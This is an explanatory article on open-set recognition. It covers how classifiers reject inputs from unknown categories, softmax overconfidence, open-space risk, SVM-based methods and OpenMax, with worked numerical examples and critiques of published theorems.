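# Open-set recognition: how classifiers detect unknown categories and learn them over time

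## What is open-set recognition, and how does it differ from ordinary classification?

Open-set recognition is a problem in machine learning. It concerns classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to assign each input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, to one category from a list. An ordinary classifier always answers with a category from its list. An open-set recogniser can also answer "unknown", and should do so whenever an input belongs to a category that the training examples did not include. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two cases where this matters: a food classifier to which users upload selfies, and a self-driving car that meets an object absent from its training data and should hand control to the driver.

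Open-world recognition extends open-set recognition. The rejected inputs are labeled, usually by people, and the system learns the new categories while it remains in use.

### From a photograph to a wrong label

The standard illustration comes from *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013), the paper that first defined the problem formally. In it, a classifier has to recognise dogs. Its training data also contain birds and frogs, and in use it is given images of a raccoon and an owl. For a simpler version, suppose a developer trains a classifier to name dogs, birds and frogs, and a user then submits a photograph of a raccoon.

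The classifier first converts the photograph into features, a list of numbers that summarises what is in the image. Each list is a point in feature space, and training arranges that space so that dogs land near other dogs and frogs near other frogs. A raccoon has fur, four legs and a muzzle, so its point will probably fall closer to the dogs than to the other two groups.

From the features the classifier computes one raw score for each known class. In a neural network these scores are the logits. Say the raccoon gets 4.0 for dog, 1.0 for bird and 0.5 for frog. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

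S_c(x) = e^(l_c(x)) / Σ_c′ e^(l_c′(x))

Here l_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, and the denominator sums over all the known classes. For the raccoon, the result is 0.926 for dog, 0.046 for bird and 0.028 for frog, so the user sees "dog, 93%".

The 93% is calculated correctly, but it only compares the dog with two alternatives, because the denominator has terms only for dogs, birds and frogs. Softmax also makes the answer look more certain than the raw scores warrant, because the exponential turns a three-point gap between two logits into a twentyfold ratio between their probabilities. The output depends only on the gaps between logits, so if all three drop by 3.5 and the evidence for every class is weak, the output is still 93% dog.

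In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a small network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows similar errors in a much larger image classifier, which labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead".

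Classifiers that don't use softmax can make the same error. Scheirer and colleagues illustrated it with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary is labelled a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data, and the raccoon is on that side. They called the danger of labelling inputs so far from the training data "open-space risk".

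### Known classes, known negatives and unknown classes

Closed-set classification assumes that every test input belongs to a known class, meaning a category that the classifier has learned to name. Open-set recognition drops this assumption. The classifier must name inputs from known classes correctly and also reject inputs from unknown classes, which appear in use but were absent from training. Both requirements are needed, because a classifier could meet the second one alone by answering "unknown" to every input, which would make it useless.

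Between the two kinds of class lies a third that causes a good deal of confusion. A developer can collect examples of things that the system should reject, say cats and cars, and train the animal classifier to treat them as "none of these". These are known negatives. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, set the categories out in the language of sets. Of all possible classes, which they take to be infinite in number, a finite set C contains the classes of interest. Everything outside C needs rejecting. Training can include only a small part of that outside, the background set B, and the remainder, A, turns up for the first time in use. Dhamija and colleagues call the members of B "known unknowns" and those of A "unknown unknowns". (In a system that recognises one class at a time, a known class can double as a negative: frogs are negatives for the dog recogniser.)

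Known negatives help only to the extent that they resemble the unknown inputs the classifier later receives. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as negatives, then tested it on Devanagari characters. Most of these characters fell into the background region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some received high probabilities for a digit. Adding an "other" category therefore does not make a closed-set classifier reliable for open-set recognition.

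Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, add a fourth kind of class, which has no training examples but does have some description, such as a list of attributes. Given the description that raccoons are grey, masked and ring-tailed, a system might identify one without any training examples of raccoons. This task is called zero-shot learning, and it requires information that open-set recognition does not assume is available.

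In the open-world setting, the set of known classes grows over time. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) write K_t for the set of known classes at time t and reserve the label 0 for "unknown". They define open-world recognition in three parts: a recognition function that returns a known class or 0, a labelling process for the inputs that got 0, and a learning function that adds the newly labelled classes without retraining the whole system. If the labelling finds m new classes, K_(t+1) contains m more classes than K_t, and the recognition function can then return those classes instead of 0.

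### The acceptance threshold and its two errors

The simplest way to make an ordinary classifier answer "unknown" is to set an acceptance threshold. The system accepts the class with the highest score if that score exceeds the threshold, and otherwise answers "unknown". The score can be the highest softmax probability, as in the invented figures below, or another measure, such as a distance, reversed so that smaller distances give higher scores.

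| Input | Status of its class | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | known | 0.98 |
| Raccoon | unknown | 0.93 |
| Bird | known | 0.90 |
| Frog | known | 0.70 |
| Owl | unknown | 0.55 |

The system can wrongly accept an unknown animal or wrongly reject a known one. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts all three known animals and rejects the owl, but it also accepts the raccoon. Rejecting the raccoon requires a threshold of at least 0.93, which also rejects the bird and the frog. No threshold avoids both errors, because the raccoon scores higher than two of the known animals. Raising the threshold makes the first error less common but the second more common, so reducing both requires a better way of scoring.

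Which error is worse depends on the use. A face-verification system that admits strangers is worse than one that sometimes asks its owner to try again, so Scheirer and colleagues let the operator set a maximum rate of false acceptances. Setting this rate in advance is awkward because the developer can check how many known inputs pass a given limit but has no sample of future unknown classes. Bendale and Boult make the same point about calibrating a rejection threshold.

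The threshold is chosen separately, so researchers usually want a measure of the score itself. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The table has three known and two unknown inputs, which make six pairs. The dog scores higher than both unknowns, while the bird and the frog each score higher than only the owl. The known input therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

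Confidence scores can be badly inflated and still mostly rank known inputs above unknown ones. In the experiment with digits and noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 90% even though the noise averaged 91% confidence, because real digits tended to score even higher. The ranking is less reliable when the unknown inputs resemble the known ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 internet newsgroups and tested it with posts from five others, the AUROC was 75%.

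AUROC does not measure whether an accepted dog was labelled "dog". It also does not account for how rare unknown inputs are, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge. Suppose that 100 inputs in 10,000 are unknown, and that the chosen threshold rejects 80% of them and 5% of the known inputs. The rejected inputs then include 80 unknowns and 495 knowns, so a person labelling them would mostly see categories the classifier already knows.

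### Neighbouring problems

Several other research areas deal with inputs that a system should not treat as routine. They are easiest to tell apart by the data allowed in training and the output required of the system.

| Task | What training may use | What the system must output |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classification | Labelled examples of known classes | A known class |
| Classification with a reject option | The same | A known class, or "too uncertain" |
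| Novelty detection | Examples of familiar data, often without class labels | "Familiar" or "novel" |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of known classes, sometimes known negatives | A known class, or "unknown" |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Labelled examples of known classes, often with outside data | "In" or "out", usually with a class for what is in |
| Outlier detection | The whole collection at once, with no separate test stage | The items that differ from the majority |
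| Open-world recognition | As for open-set recognition, plus labels for rejected inputs over time | A known class or "unknown", from a growing list |

Classification with a reject option is the closest to open-set recognition in mechanism and perhaps the easiest to mistake for it, but Geng and colleagues stress that it still assumes every input belongs to a known class. A blurred photograph that might be a dog or a frog should be rejected because the choice is uncertain, while a sharp photograph of a raccoon should be rejected because raccoons are not among the known classes. A threshold on softmax probability handles the blurred photograph but catches the raccoon photograph only if it produces a low score. Bendale and Boult therefore describe such a threshold as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, though they keep one in their own system because some unknown inputs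 produce weak responses.

Novelty detection, unlike open-set recognition, does not require the system to name known classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats it as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with a single known class, while Yang and colleagues also include versions with several known classes, as long as the system doesn't have to tell them apart.

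The boundary with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the least settled. "Out of distribution" means that an input comes from a different source than the training data. The input may belong to a new category, such as a raccoon, which researchers call semantic shift. It may also show a known category in a new style, such as a pencil sketch of a dog, which is called covariate shift. An open-set recogniser should still label the sketch "dog", but whether an OOD detector should flag it depends on how the task is defined. Yang and colleagues report that most work in the area concerns new categories.

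They name two further differences. Tests of open-set recognition usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, for example six digits against the other four, while OOD tests take the unknown inputs from a different dataset. OOD methods also freely train on outside examples, which open-set research discourages because the extra data are hard to reconcile with its theoretical guarantees. In practice, open-set research is less strict about this. The definition by Scheirer and colleagues already includes negatives from other known classes, and Dhamija and colleagues train on background data and present the result as open-set recognition.

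For image classifiers, the terms "open-set recognition" and "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" often cover the same methods. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from each area on the other's tests and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the other. With a standard network, the highest softmax probability averaged an AUROC of 93.4% on six OOD datasets and 88.9% on four open-set tests. Using the highest logit instead raised these averages to 94.4% and 90.3%. The open-set averages are lower with either score. Classes split off from a single dataset tend to share its style, so a detector gets less help from superficial differences.

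### How the field took shape

Face recognition researchers encountered the problem early, since most people who walk past a camera are not on the watch list. Scheirer and colleagues credit evaluation work in that area with the idea of an operating threshold that a match must reach. They knew of no formal definition of open-set recognition beyond such test protocols, and in 2013 they defined it as finding the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of its error on the training data and its open-space risk.

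The open-world paper by Bendale and Boult appeared online in December 2014 and at a conference the following year. It extended the definition of open-set recognition to growing lists of classes and introduced the nearest non-outlier algorithm, which rejects inputs too far from the average of every known class. Bendale and Boult then developed OpenMax for deep networks, posting it in November 2015 and presenting it in 2016. OpenMax replaces the softmax layer and includes an estimate for "unknown". Hendrycks and Gimpel published their softmax baseline in 2016, and OOD detection grew from there into a separate field. Wang and colleagues remark that there has been little exchange of ideas between OOD detection and open-set recognition.

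The names "open-set recognition" and "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" have since begun to merge. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024 and found no open-set papers built on models that learn from images and text together. They concluded that open-set recognition had become part of "hard" OOD detection, whose newer tests divide one dataset into known and unknown classes, as open-set researchers had done before.

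## What is open-space risk, and which classifiers keep it bounded?

Open-space risk measures how much of the region that a classifier assigns to a known class lies far from every training example of that class. A classifier with high open-space risk would label many inputs "dog" that resemble none of the dogs in its training data. Scheirer and colleagues made open-space risk one of the two parts of their definition of open-set recognition, and several later methods provably limit it.

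### The definition and a worked example

The definition takes one known class at a time. A recognition function f returns 1 for an input x that the classifier accepts as a member of the class, and 0 for an input that it rejects. To decide which points are too far from the data, choose a radius r and draw a ball of that radius around each training example x_i. With one feature this ball is an interval, and with two it is a disc. Then draw a much larger ball, S_o, which encloses all the training examples and plenty of empty space around them. Open space, O, is what remains of the large ball after removing the small ones:

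O = S_o − ∪_i B_r(x_i)

This form comes from Bendale and Boult. Scheirer and colleagues had described open space only as the space far from known data, without an explicit radius. Both papers then define the risk as a ratio of integrals:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_(S_o) f(x) dx

Because f is 1 where the classifier accepts a point and 0 elsewhere, the numerator is the volume of open space the classifier accepts and the denominator is the total volume it accepts.

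The definition uses volume as a substitute for probability. Weighting each region by the chance that an unknown input falls there would be better, but nobody has a sample of future unknown inputs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore rely on the principle of indifference, a rule in probability theory that gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The definition needs an enclosing ball because a constant probability density over an infinite space cannot total 1. Scheirer and colleagues call the ratio "only one theoretical possibility". Other definitions could include how serious different errors are or how frequent the classes are, but they would require further assumptions about classes that are missing from the data.

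Suppose a class has three training examples, with values 1, 2 and 3 on a single feature, and let r be 1. The small balls are the intervals from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, which together cover 0 to 4. If the enclosing interval runs from −20 to 20, everything in it below 0 or above 4 is open space. The following three rules all accept every training example.

| Rule | Length accepted | Part in open space | Open-space risk |
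|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything above 0 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Accept within 2.5 of the mean | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Accept within 2 of the mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the enclosing interval instead extends to 200 in each direction, the risk of accepting everything above 0 rises to 196/200, or 0.98. The other two values stay the same, because those rules accept nothing beyond 4.5.

The literature often speaks of classifiers with "bounded open-space risk". The phrase is slightly misleading, because the risk is a ratio that never exceeds 1 for any classifier. It means that the accepted region is bounded. Once the enclosing ball contains all of a bounded region, enlarging the ball further leaves the risk unchanged. For a region like the half-line above 0, the risk approaches 1 as the ball grows.

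A classifier could reach zero open-space risk by accepting only a tiny interval around one training example. Scheirer and colleagues prevent this by adding the empirical risk R_E, the error measured on the training data, with a weight λ:

minimise R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

In the example, accepting only inputs within 0.5 of the mean gives zero open-space risk but rejects the training examples at 1 and 3. If R_E is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong, the total is λ × 2/3. The half-line's total is 0.8, so the narrow rule has the lower total only when λ is below 1.2. Accepting inputs within 2 of the mean gives a total of 0, which is lower than both. Scheirer and colleagues preferred a different empirical risk, the inverse of the F-measure, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are correct with the share of true members accepted.

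Accepting a known negative adds to the empirical risk. Suppose the class is "dog" and a training image of a frog lies at 3.5. That point is within 1 of a dog, so it isn't in open space, and accepting it adds nothing to R_O but does count as a training error. Accepting an unknown animal at 3.5 would add to neither risk.

### A second plane for linear classifiers

A linear support vector machine (SVM) accepts everything on one side of its flat boundary, as the half-line rule does with one feature. Scheirer and colleagues calculated that the risk with d features is about 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d, where r_y is the radius of a ball containing the training data and r_o is the radius of the enclosing ball. If the enclosing ball is twice as wide as the data, the risk is 0.5 with one feature and 0.999 with ten. One of the image descriptors in their experiments had 3,780 features.

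Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's own, on the far side of the class. The machine accepts only inputs between the two planes, a region known as a slab. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary linear SVM and compute its score for every training example.
2. Place the far plane at the highest score of any example from the class.
3. Move both planes one training score at a time, for as long as this lowers the sum of a slab-specific open-space risk and the empirical risk.
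4. Shift each plane a little further according to two settings, the "pressures", with which the user makes the machine more or less strict on either side.

The risk for a slab is easier to compute than a ratio of volumes. Let w be the distance between the planes and w⁺ the width needed to include all the positive training data. Apart from optional terms for the margins near the planes, the risk is w/w⁺ + w⁺/w. It is lowest, at 2, when the slab is as wide as the data, and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half that width.

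Scheirer and colleagues tested the 1-vs-set machine on photographs. In the smaller of two set-ups, each classifier was trained on 70 images of one class and 14 images from each of five other classes, then tested on 30 new images of its class and 435 images from 87 negative classes. The training images came from one collection and the negative test images from another. Across both set-ups and two kinds of image feature, the 1-vs-set machine had a significantly higher F-measure than the corresponding linear SVM in all but one comparison.

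However, the slab does not bound the accepted region. Scheirer and colleagues conclude that its open-space risk is zero because the fraction of a ball that a slab of fixed thickness fills approaches zero as the ball grows. Their calculation divides by the volume of the whole ball, but their definition divides by the volume of the accepted region. For example, with two features, a slab of thickness 2 that passes near the centre of a disc of radius 100 covers about 400 of the disc's 31,416 units of area, or 1.3%. If the training data all lie within 2 units of the centre, at most 8 of those 400 units are near the data, so at least 98% of the accepted region is open space. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) also concludes that the risk remains, because the slab still occupies infinite space.

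The second plane evidently still helps. It excludes a large region beyond the class that an ordinary SVM would accept, and some of the test images fell in that region.

### Scores that fall with distance

To bound the accepted region in every direction, a classifier needs a score that falls as an input moves away from the training data. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), Scheirer, Jain and Boult called such scores abating and used them to build the compact abating probability model. In this model, the probability of belonging to a class decreases towards open space, and a threshold cuts it off. "Compact" here means, roughly, that the accepted region is finite and includes its edge.

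A classifier could score each input as e^(−s), where s is the distance to the nearest of the three earlier training examples at 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.37 accepts inputs up to a distance of 1, which gives zero open-space risk when r is 1. A threshold of 0.1 accepts inputs up to a distance of 2.3. The accepted interval is then 6.6 units long, of which 2.6 are open space, so the risk is 0.39. The accepted region stays bounded only if the score falls below the threshold far from the training examples. If the score levelled off at 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 would accept every input.

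The same paper introduced the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM). The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. It suits this task because the examples closest to the boundary, which are the hardest to classify, have the most extreme scores for their class. In the W-SVM, a one-class SVM trained only on examples of the class in question first rejects any input that is too far from them. An ordinary SVM then estimates the probability that the input belongs to the class and the probability that it does not come from the known negatives. The final score is the product of these two probabilities.

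Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) explain in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that only the one-class stage bounds the accepted region; Weibull fitting alone does not. The Pi-SVM, a related method (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014), fits a Weibull distribution to an SVM's scores without a separate one-class stage, and it can accept an unbounded region. According to the project page at UCCS, the university in Colorado Springs where Boult's group worked, the W-SVM is generally more accurate than the Pi-SVM but takes more computation to run.

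Mendes Júnior and colleagues also showed when an ordinary SVM with a curved boundary has a bounded region. Such an SVM usually uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two points as e^(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The similarity is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. To score an input, the SVM takes a weighted sum of the input's similarities to stored training examples, with positive weights for members of the class and negative weights for the others, and adds a constant b, called the bias. It accepts the input if the total is positive.

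Far from all the stored examples, every similarity is close to 0, so the SVM's score is close to its bias, b. If b is negative, the SVM rejects all sufficiently distant inputs, so its accepted region is bounded. If b is positive, it accepts all sufficiently distant inputs.

For example, suppose γ is 1 and the SVM stores one dog at 0 and one frog at 3, with weights of 1 and −1. With b = −0.1, it accepts an input at 0 and rejects one at 100. With b = 0.1, it still rejects inputs near the frog but accepts the input at 100 and all other distant inputs. When b is 0, the outcome depends on the layout of the data. Here the SVM accepts every input below 1.5, because these are closer to the dog than to the frog.

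Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that the bias is usually negative when an SVM separates one class from all the others, because examples of the other classes tend to surround it. When an SVM separates only two classes, the bias is negative about half the time. Their specialized SVM (SSVM) adds the term λb to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes the bias down, and it discards any settings that leave the bias at 0 or above on validation data. They have no proof that settings chosen this way will also produce a negative bias on the full training set, but the bias was always negative in their experiments.

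The table lists these results, most of which come from a comparison by Mendes Júnior and colleagues. It also includes the extreme value machine of Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), which fits a separate Weibull distribution around individual training examples and rejects inputs that are outliers for all of them.

| Classifier | Treatment of inputs far from all training data | Bounded region? |
|---|---|---|
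| Linear SVM | Accepts those on one side of a plane | No |
| 1-vs-set machine | Accepts those between two planes | No |
| RBF SVM | Accepts or rejects according to the bias | If the bias is negative |
| Pi-SVM | Can accept them for some values of the bias | Not guaranteed |
| One-class SVM with an RBF kernel | Rejects | Yes |
| W-SVM | Rejects in its one-class stage | Yes |
| Extreme value machine | Rejects | Yes |
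| SSVM | Rejects | Yes, once training gives a negative bias |

A bounded region does not always give much better results. Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared these methods on about twenty datasets, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes known and the rest unknown. The SSVM ranked first on most measures, but the extreme value machine and the Pi-SVM were close behind, and the Pi-SVM does not guarantee a bounded region. One likely reason is that few unknown inputs in these datasets were far enough from the known classes for the guarantee to matter.

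### Why a softmax over distances fails

A classifier can work entirely with distances and still fail to reject distant inputs. The nearest class mean (NCM) classifier assigns an input to the class whose average feature vector is closest. To obtain probabilities, developers often pass the distances d(x, μ_c) from the input x to each class mean μ_c through a softmax:

p(c|x) = e^(−d(x, μ_c)/2) / Σ_c′ e^(−d(x, μ_c′)/2)

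Suppose two classes have means at 0 and 5, and an input arrives at −100. Its distances to the means are 100 and 105. The softmax depends only on the difference of 5, so the class at 0 gets a probability of 0.92. Every other input below 0 gives that class the same probability, because its distances also differ by 5.

Many NCM classifiers use squared distances, which makes the problem worse. The input at −100 has squared distances of 10,000 and 11,025, so its probability for the class at 0 differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^200. An input exactly on the mean of that class gets a slightly lower probability, 0.999996. A threshold of 0.95 would reject an input at 2, which gets 0.92, but accept the one at −100. Any threshold that accepts the class mean also accepts the distant input.

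Bendale and Boult warn about this behaviour and trace it to the denominator, which covers only the known classes. Adding a class also changes the denominator, so the same input can get a different probability for "dog" after the system learns "raccoon". They say that rejecting inputs close to the boundary of a linear SVM also fails to control open-space risk, as does applying a threshold to the output of a convolutional neural network. In both cases the score can stay high far from the data.

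The nearest non-outlier algorithm solves the problem for NCM by leaving out the denominator. It scores each class separately, using a function that falls to zero at a fixed distance from the class mean.

### Two theorems about abating scores

Bendale and Boult proved two theorems meant to show that a distance-based classifier of this kind keeps open-space risk bounded. One concerns sums of abating scores, and the other linear projections, which classifiers use to reduce the number of features.

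According to the theorem on sums, a weighted sum of several compact abating probability models for the same class, with weights between 0 and 1, can be thresholded to keep open-space risk within any desired limit, including zero. In the proof, each model has a threshold at which it accepts only points in a compact region without open space. With a suitable threshold, the sum accepts nothing outside the union of these regions, and a finite union of such regions is also compact and contains no open space.

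With training examples at 1, 2 and 3, the theorem holds provided that the developer sets the threshold for the sum of the scores itself and doesn't reuse one from the individual models. Each example has its own score, e^(−s), where s is now the distance to that example. With a threshold of 0.37, each model accepts only points within a distance of 1 of its example, so none of the three accepts any open space. The sum, however, stays above 0.37 from −0.4 to 4.4, because each score contributes a little even at points that all three models reject. The open-space risk is then 0.17. Raising the threshold to about 0.55 cuts the accepted interval back to 0 to 4 and the risk to zero.

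Class means pose a more serious difficulty, because the theorem requires scores that fall with distance from the training examples, and a mean need not be near any of them. Suppose that a class has training examples only at 0 and 10, as might happen with photographs of dogs taken indoors and outdoors, so that its mean is 5. With r = 1, any rule that accepts inputs within 4 of the mean accepts only open space, so its risk is 1. Extending the limit to 6 takes in both training examples and their surroundings, but 8 of the 12 accepted units are still open space, a risk of two thirds. No other limit gives a lower risk, so a rule built around the mean cannot achieve low open-space risk for this class, even though its score falls steadily with distance from the mean.

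Even where zero open-space risk is possible, it may be useless, because the classifier accepts only inputs within distance r of some training example. If r is small, it will reject many new photographs of dogs. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that at a zero-risk threshold "there may be minimal or no generalization ability".

The theorem on projections covers a classifier that uses a linear map T to turn n features into m features, then applies an abating score to the projected input T(x). Bendale and Boult define the projected open space O′ as the set of points T(x) for all x in the original open space O. They state that if the risk measured with O′ is at most δ, the risk in the original space is less than εδ for some number ε. In their words, "managing open set risk" after the projection also manages it before.

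A simple example, which is not in the paper, shows how little this covers. It has two features, a single training example at (0, 0), r = 1 and an enclosing disc of radius 100, and T keeps only the first feature. An input at (0, 50) is 50 units from the training example, far out in open space, but T maps both points to 0. Every classifier that accepts the training example after the projection therefore also accepts this input.

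If the classifier accepts projected distances up to 1, it accepts every point in a strip 2 units wide that crosses the whole disc. The strip has an area of about 400, while the region within 1 unit of the training example has an area of 3.1, so more than 99% of the accepted region is open space.

This example is consistent with the theorem because of how the theorem defines O′. The point (0, 50) lies in open space and projects to 0, so 0 belongs to O′. Every other projected value the classifier accepts is likewise the projection of some point in open space. The risk measured with O′ is therefore 1 for any classifier that accepts anything, so it never meets the condition that it be small. The same happens whenever a map discards at least one dimension and the enclosing ball is large enough.

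The theorem would be false if projected open space were defined as everything farther than r from the projected training examples. Under that definition, the classifier in the example would have a risk above 0.99 before the projection and zero risk after it. Maps that discard no dimension avoid this problem because they rescale accepted volume and open-space volume by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

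The preprint that Bendale and Boult posted in December 2014 and the 2015 conference version define O′ identically and give essentially the same proof. Both also include a partial warning that if the projected risk is above zero, the original risk may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

The nearest non-outlier algorithm projects inputs onto fewer features, so it can limit their distance from a class mean only in the projected space. How much this matters depends on the discarded features. A projection trained to distinguish dogs from frogs may discard a feature that records a ringed tail, since neither animal has one, but that feature might be the best evidence that a raccoon is not a dog.

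### The arbitrary radius and the trouble with volume

The definition does not set a value for r, and the choice can greatly change the measured risk. In the example with training points at 1, 2 and 3, the rule that accepts inputs within 2 of the mean has zero open-space risk when r is 1. With the same rule and data, the risk is 0.25 when r is 0.5 and 0.7 when r is 0.2. A radius chosen for one set of features also does not transfer to another, because it depends on their units.

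With many features, the ratio rises from 0 to nearly 1 when a classifier accepts points even slightly beyond r. Suppose that a class has one training example and a classifier accepts everything within 1.1r of it. The open-space risk is 1 − 1/1.1^d, where d is the number of features. It equals 0.09 for one feature, 0.61 for ten and 0.9999 for a hundred. With a hundred features, the ratio is therefore almost the same for a classifier that accepts points slightly beyond r as for one that accepts points far beyond it. Scheirer and colleagues recognised that the ratio may be intractable to compute, so they replaced it with a simpler formula for the 1-vs-set machine.

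Boundedness, the weaker requirement, is too easy to meet in deep networks. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that a network with bounded inputs and bounded internal functions can produce only features that lie within some finite box. Photographs meet the condition on inputs because pixel values have a fixed range. Any classifier built on such features becomes bounded if it rejects everything outside the box, but this changes none of its answers because no real input lands there. The review concludes that boundedness is not important for deep features. In the one-feature example, accepting everything from −20 to 20 is also a bounded rule, and its open-space risk is 0.9.

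Volume is also a poor stand-in for the probability of meeting an unknown input. The half-line rule has an open-space risk of 0.8, while the rule that accepts within 2 of the mean has a risk of 0. If a system trained on dogs met only wolves as unknowns, and their features all fell between 3 and 4, both rules would accept every wolf. If the unknown animals all fell around −10, both rules would reject every one. The rules make the same errors in each case despite the large difference in their open-space risk. The half-line does worse only if some unknown inputs fall above 4, and the volume of that region gives no information about how many will.

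The volume of a region also depends on how the developer represents the data. Within the enclosing interval, the half-line rule accepts everything from 0 to 20, and 80% of that length lies above 4. If the developer replaces the feature with its cube root, the same inputs range from 0 to 2.71, and the point 4 moves to 1.59. Only 42% of the accepted length now lies above that point, although the classifier can make exactly the same decisions as before. Neural networks apply many such non-linear transformations in sequence, so there is no obvious version of the features in which equal volumes should mean equal probabilities.

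*Learning Bounds for Openset Learning* develops a theory of risk based instead on the errors a classifier makes on unknown classes. Such a theory requires assumptions about where unknown inputs fall, which Scheirer and colleagues had wanted to minimize.

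## Do deep networks need a special method to reject unknown classes?

A trained deep network can reject unknown classes using an acceptance threshold on one of its existing outputs. Since 2015, researchers have proposed many methods intended to do better, some replacing the final layer and others changing the training. Comparisons since 2021 suggest that much of their apparent advantage came from testing them against poorly trained networks, although special methods still help in some cases.

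### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult developed OpenMax to replace softmax. It compares an input's activation vector (its full list of logits) with the typical activation vector of each known class. When the two are far apart, it moves part of the score to an extra "unknown" class.

The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of its images to get a mean activation vector.
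2. Measure the distance of each image from the mean of its class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, of which Bendale and Boult used 20 per class. For an input at any given distance, this distribution gives a probability w that the input is an outlier for the class.

The network then handles each new input as follows:

1. Rank the classes by logit and select the top α of them.
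2. Give the class at rank i the weight ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × w_i, and give every class outside the top α a weight of 1.
3. Multiply each logit by its weight, and add up the amounts removed to get a logit for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The formula here uses w_i, following the paper's description of the method. The formula printed in the paper has 1 − w_i instead, which would penalise inputs for being close to the mean.

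The raccoon from the earlier example has logits of 4.0 for dog, 1.0 for bird and 0.5 for frog. If the mean activation vector is (7, 1, 0) for dogs and (1, 7, 1) for birds, the raccoon is 3.04 from the dog mean and 6.73 from the bird mean. We also assume that w = 1 − e^(−(d/2)²) at distance d for both classes, and that α is 3.

| Class | Logit | Outlier probability w | Weight | Revised logit | OpenMax probability |
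|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.21 |
| Bird | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Frog | 0.5 | has no effect at rank 3 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | 2.7 | 0.64 |

Softmax gives "dog" a 93% probability, but OpenMax gives "unknown" 64% and rejects the image. An image of a real dog has logits of 6.5, 1.2 and 0.3, which are only 0.62 from the dog mean, so OpenMax still gives "dog" a 99% probability.

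Bendale and Boult measured distance between whole activation vectors because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead also raises the logits of other sharks and of large fish. An artificial image constructed to get a high hammerhead score usually lacks this pattern, so it is far from the hammerhead mean even if its softmax probability is close to 1. But an unknown species of shark may reproduce the pattern, and OpenMax can then fail to reject it. Bendale and Boult also claim a bound on open-space risk, but they derive it from the two theorems on abating scores and linear projections, so the bound shares their weaknesses.

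Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognize 1,000 categories, which labelled about 57% of known images correctly. The test contained 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from 360 unknown categories and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It reached an F-measure of 0.595, against 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same activation vectors. Half of the images that OpenMax should reject were artificial, so the overall gain does not show how much it helps with real photographs of unknown classes.

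Sun and Dong (2023) report in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that researchers gradually abandoned scores based on extreme value theory because the scores were complex to compute. Softmax with a threshold remained in wide use.

### Training with unknown classes in mind

OpenMax doesn't change the network's features. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that if raccoons and dogs overlap in feature space, no later processing can separate them. Other methods therefore change the training to try to keep unknown inputs away from the known classes.

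One approach is to learn a representation of what each class is not. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, called this representation a "reciprocal point". The farther an image is from the reciprocal point for dogs, the higher its score for "dog".

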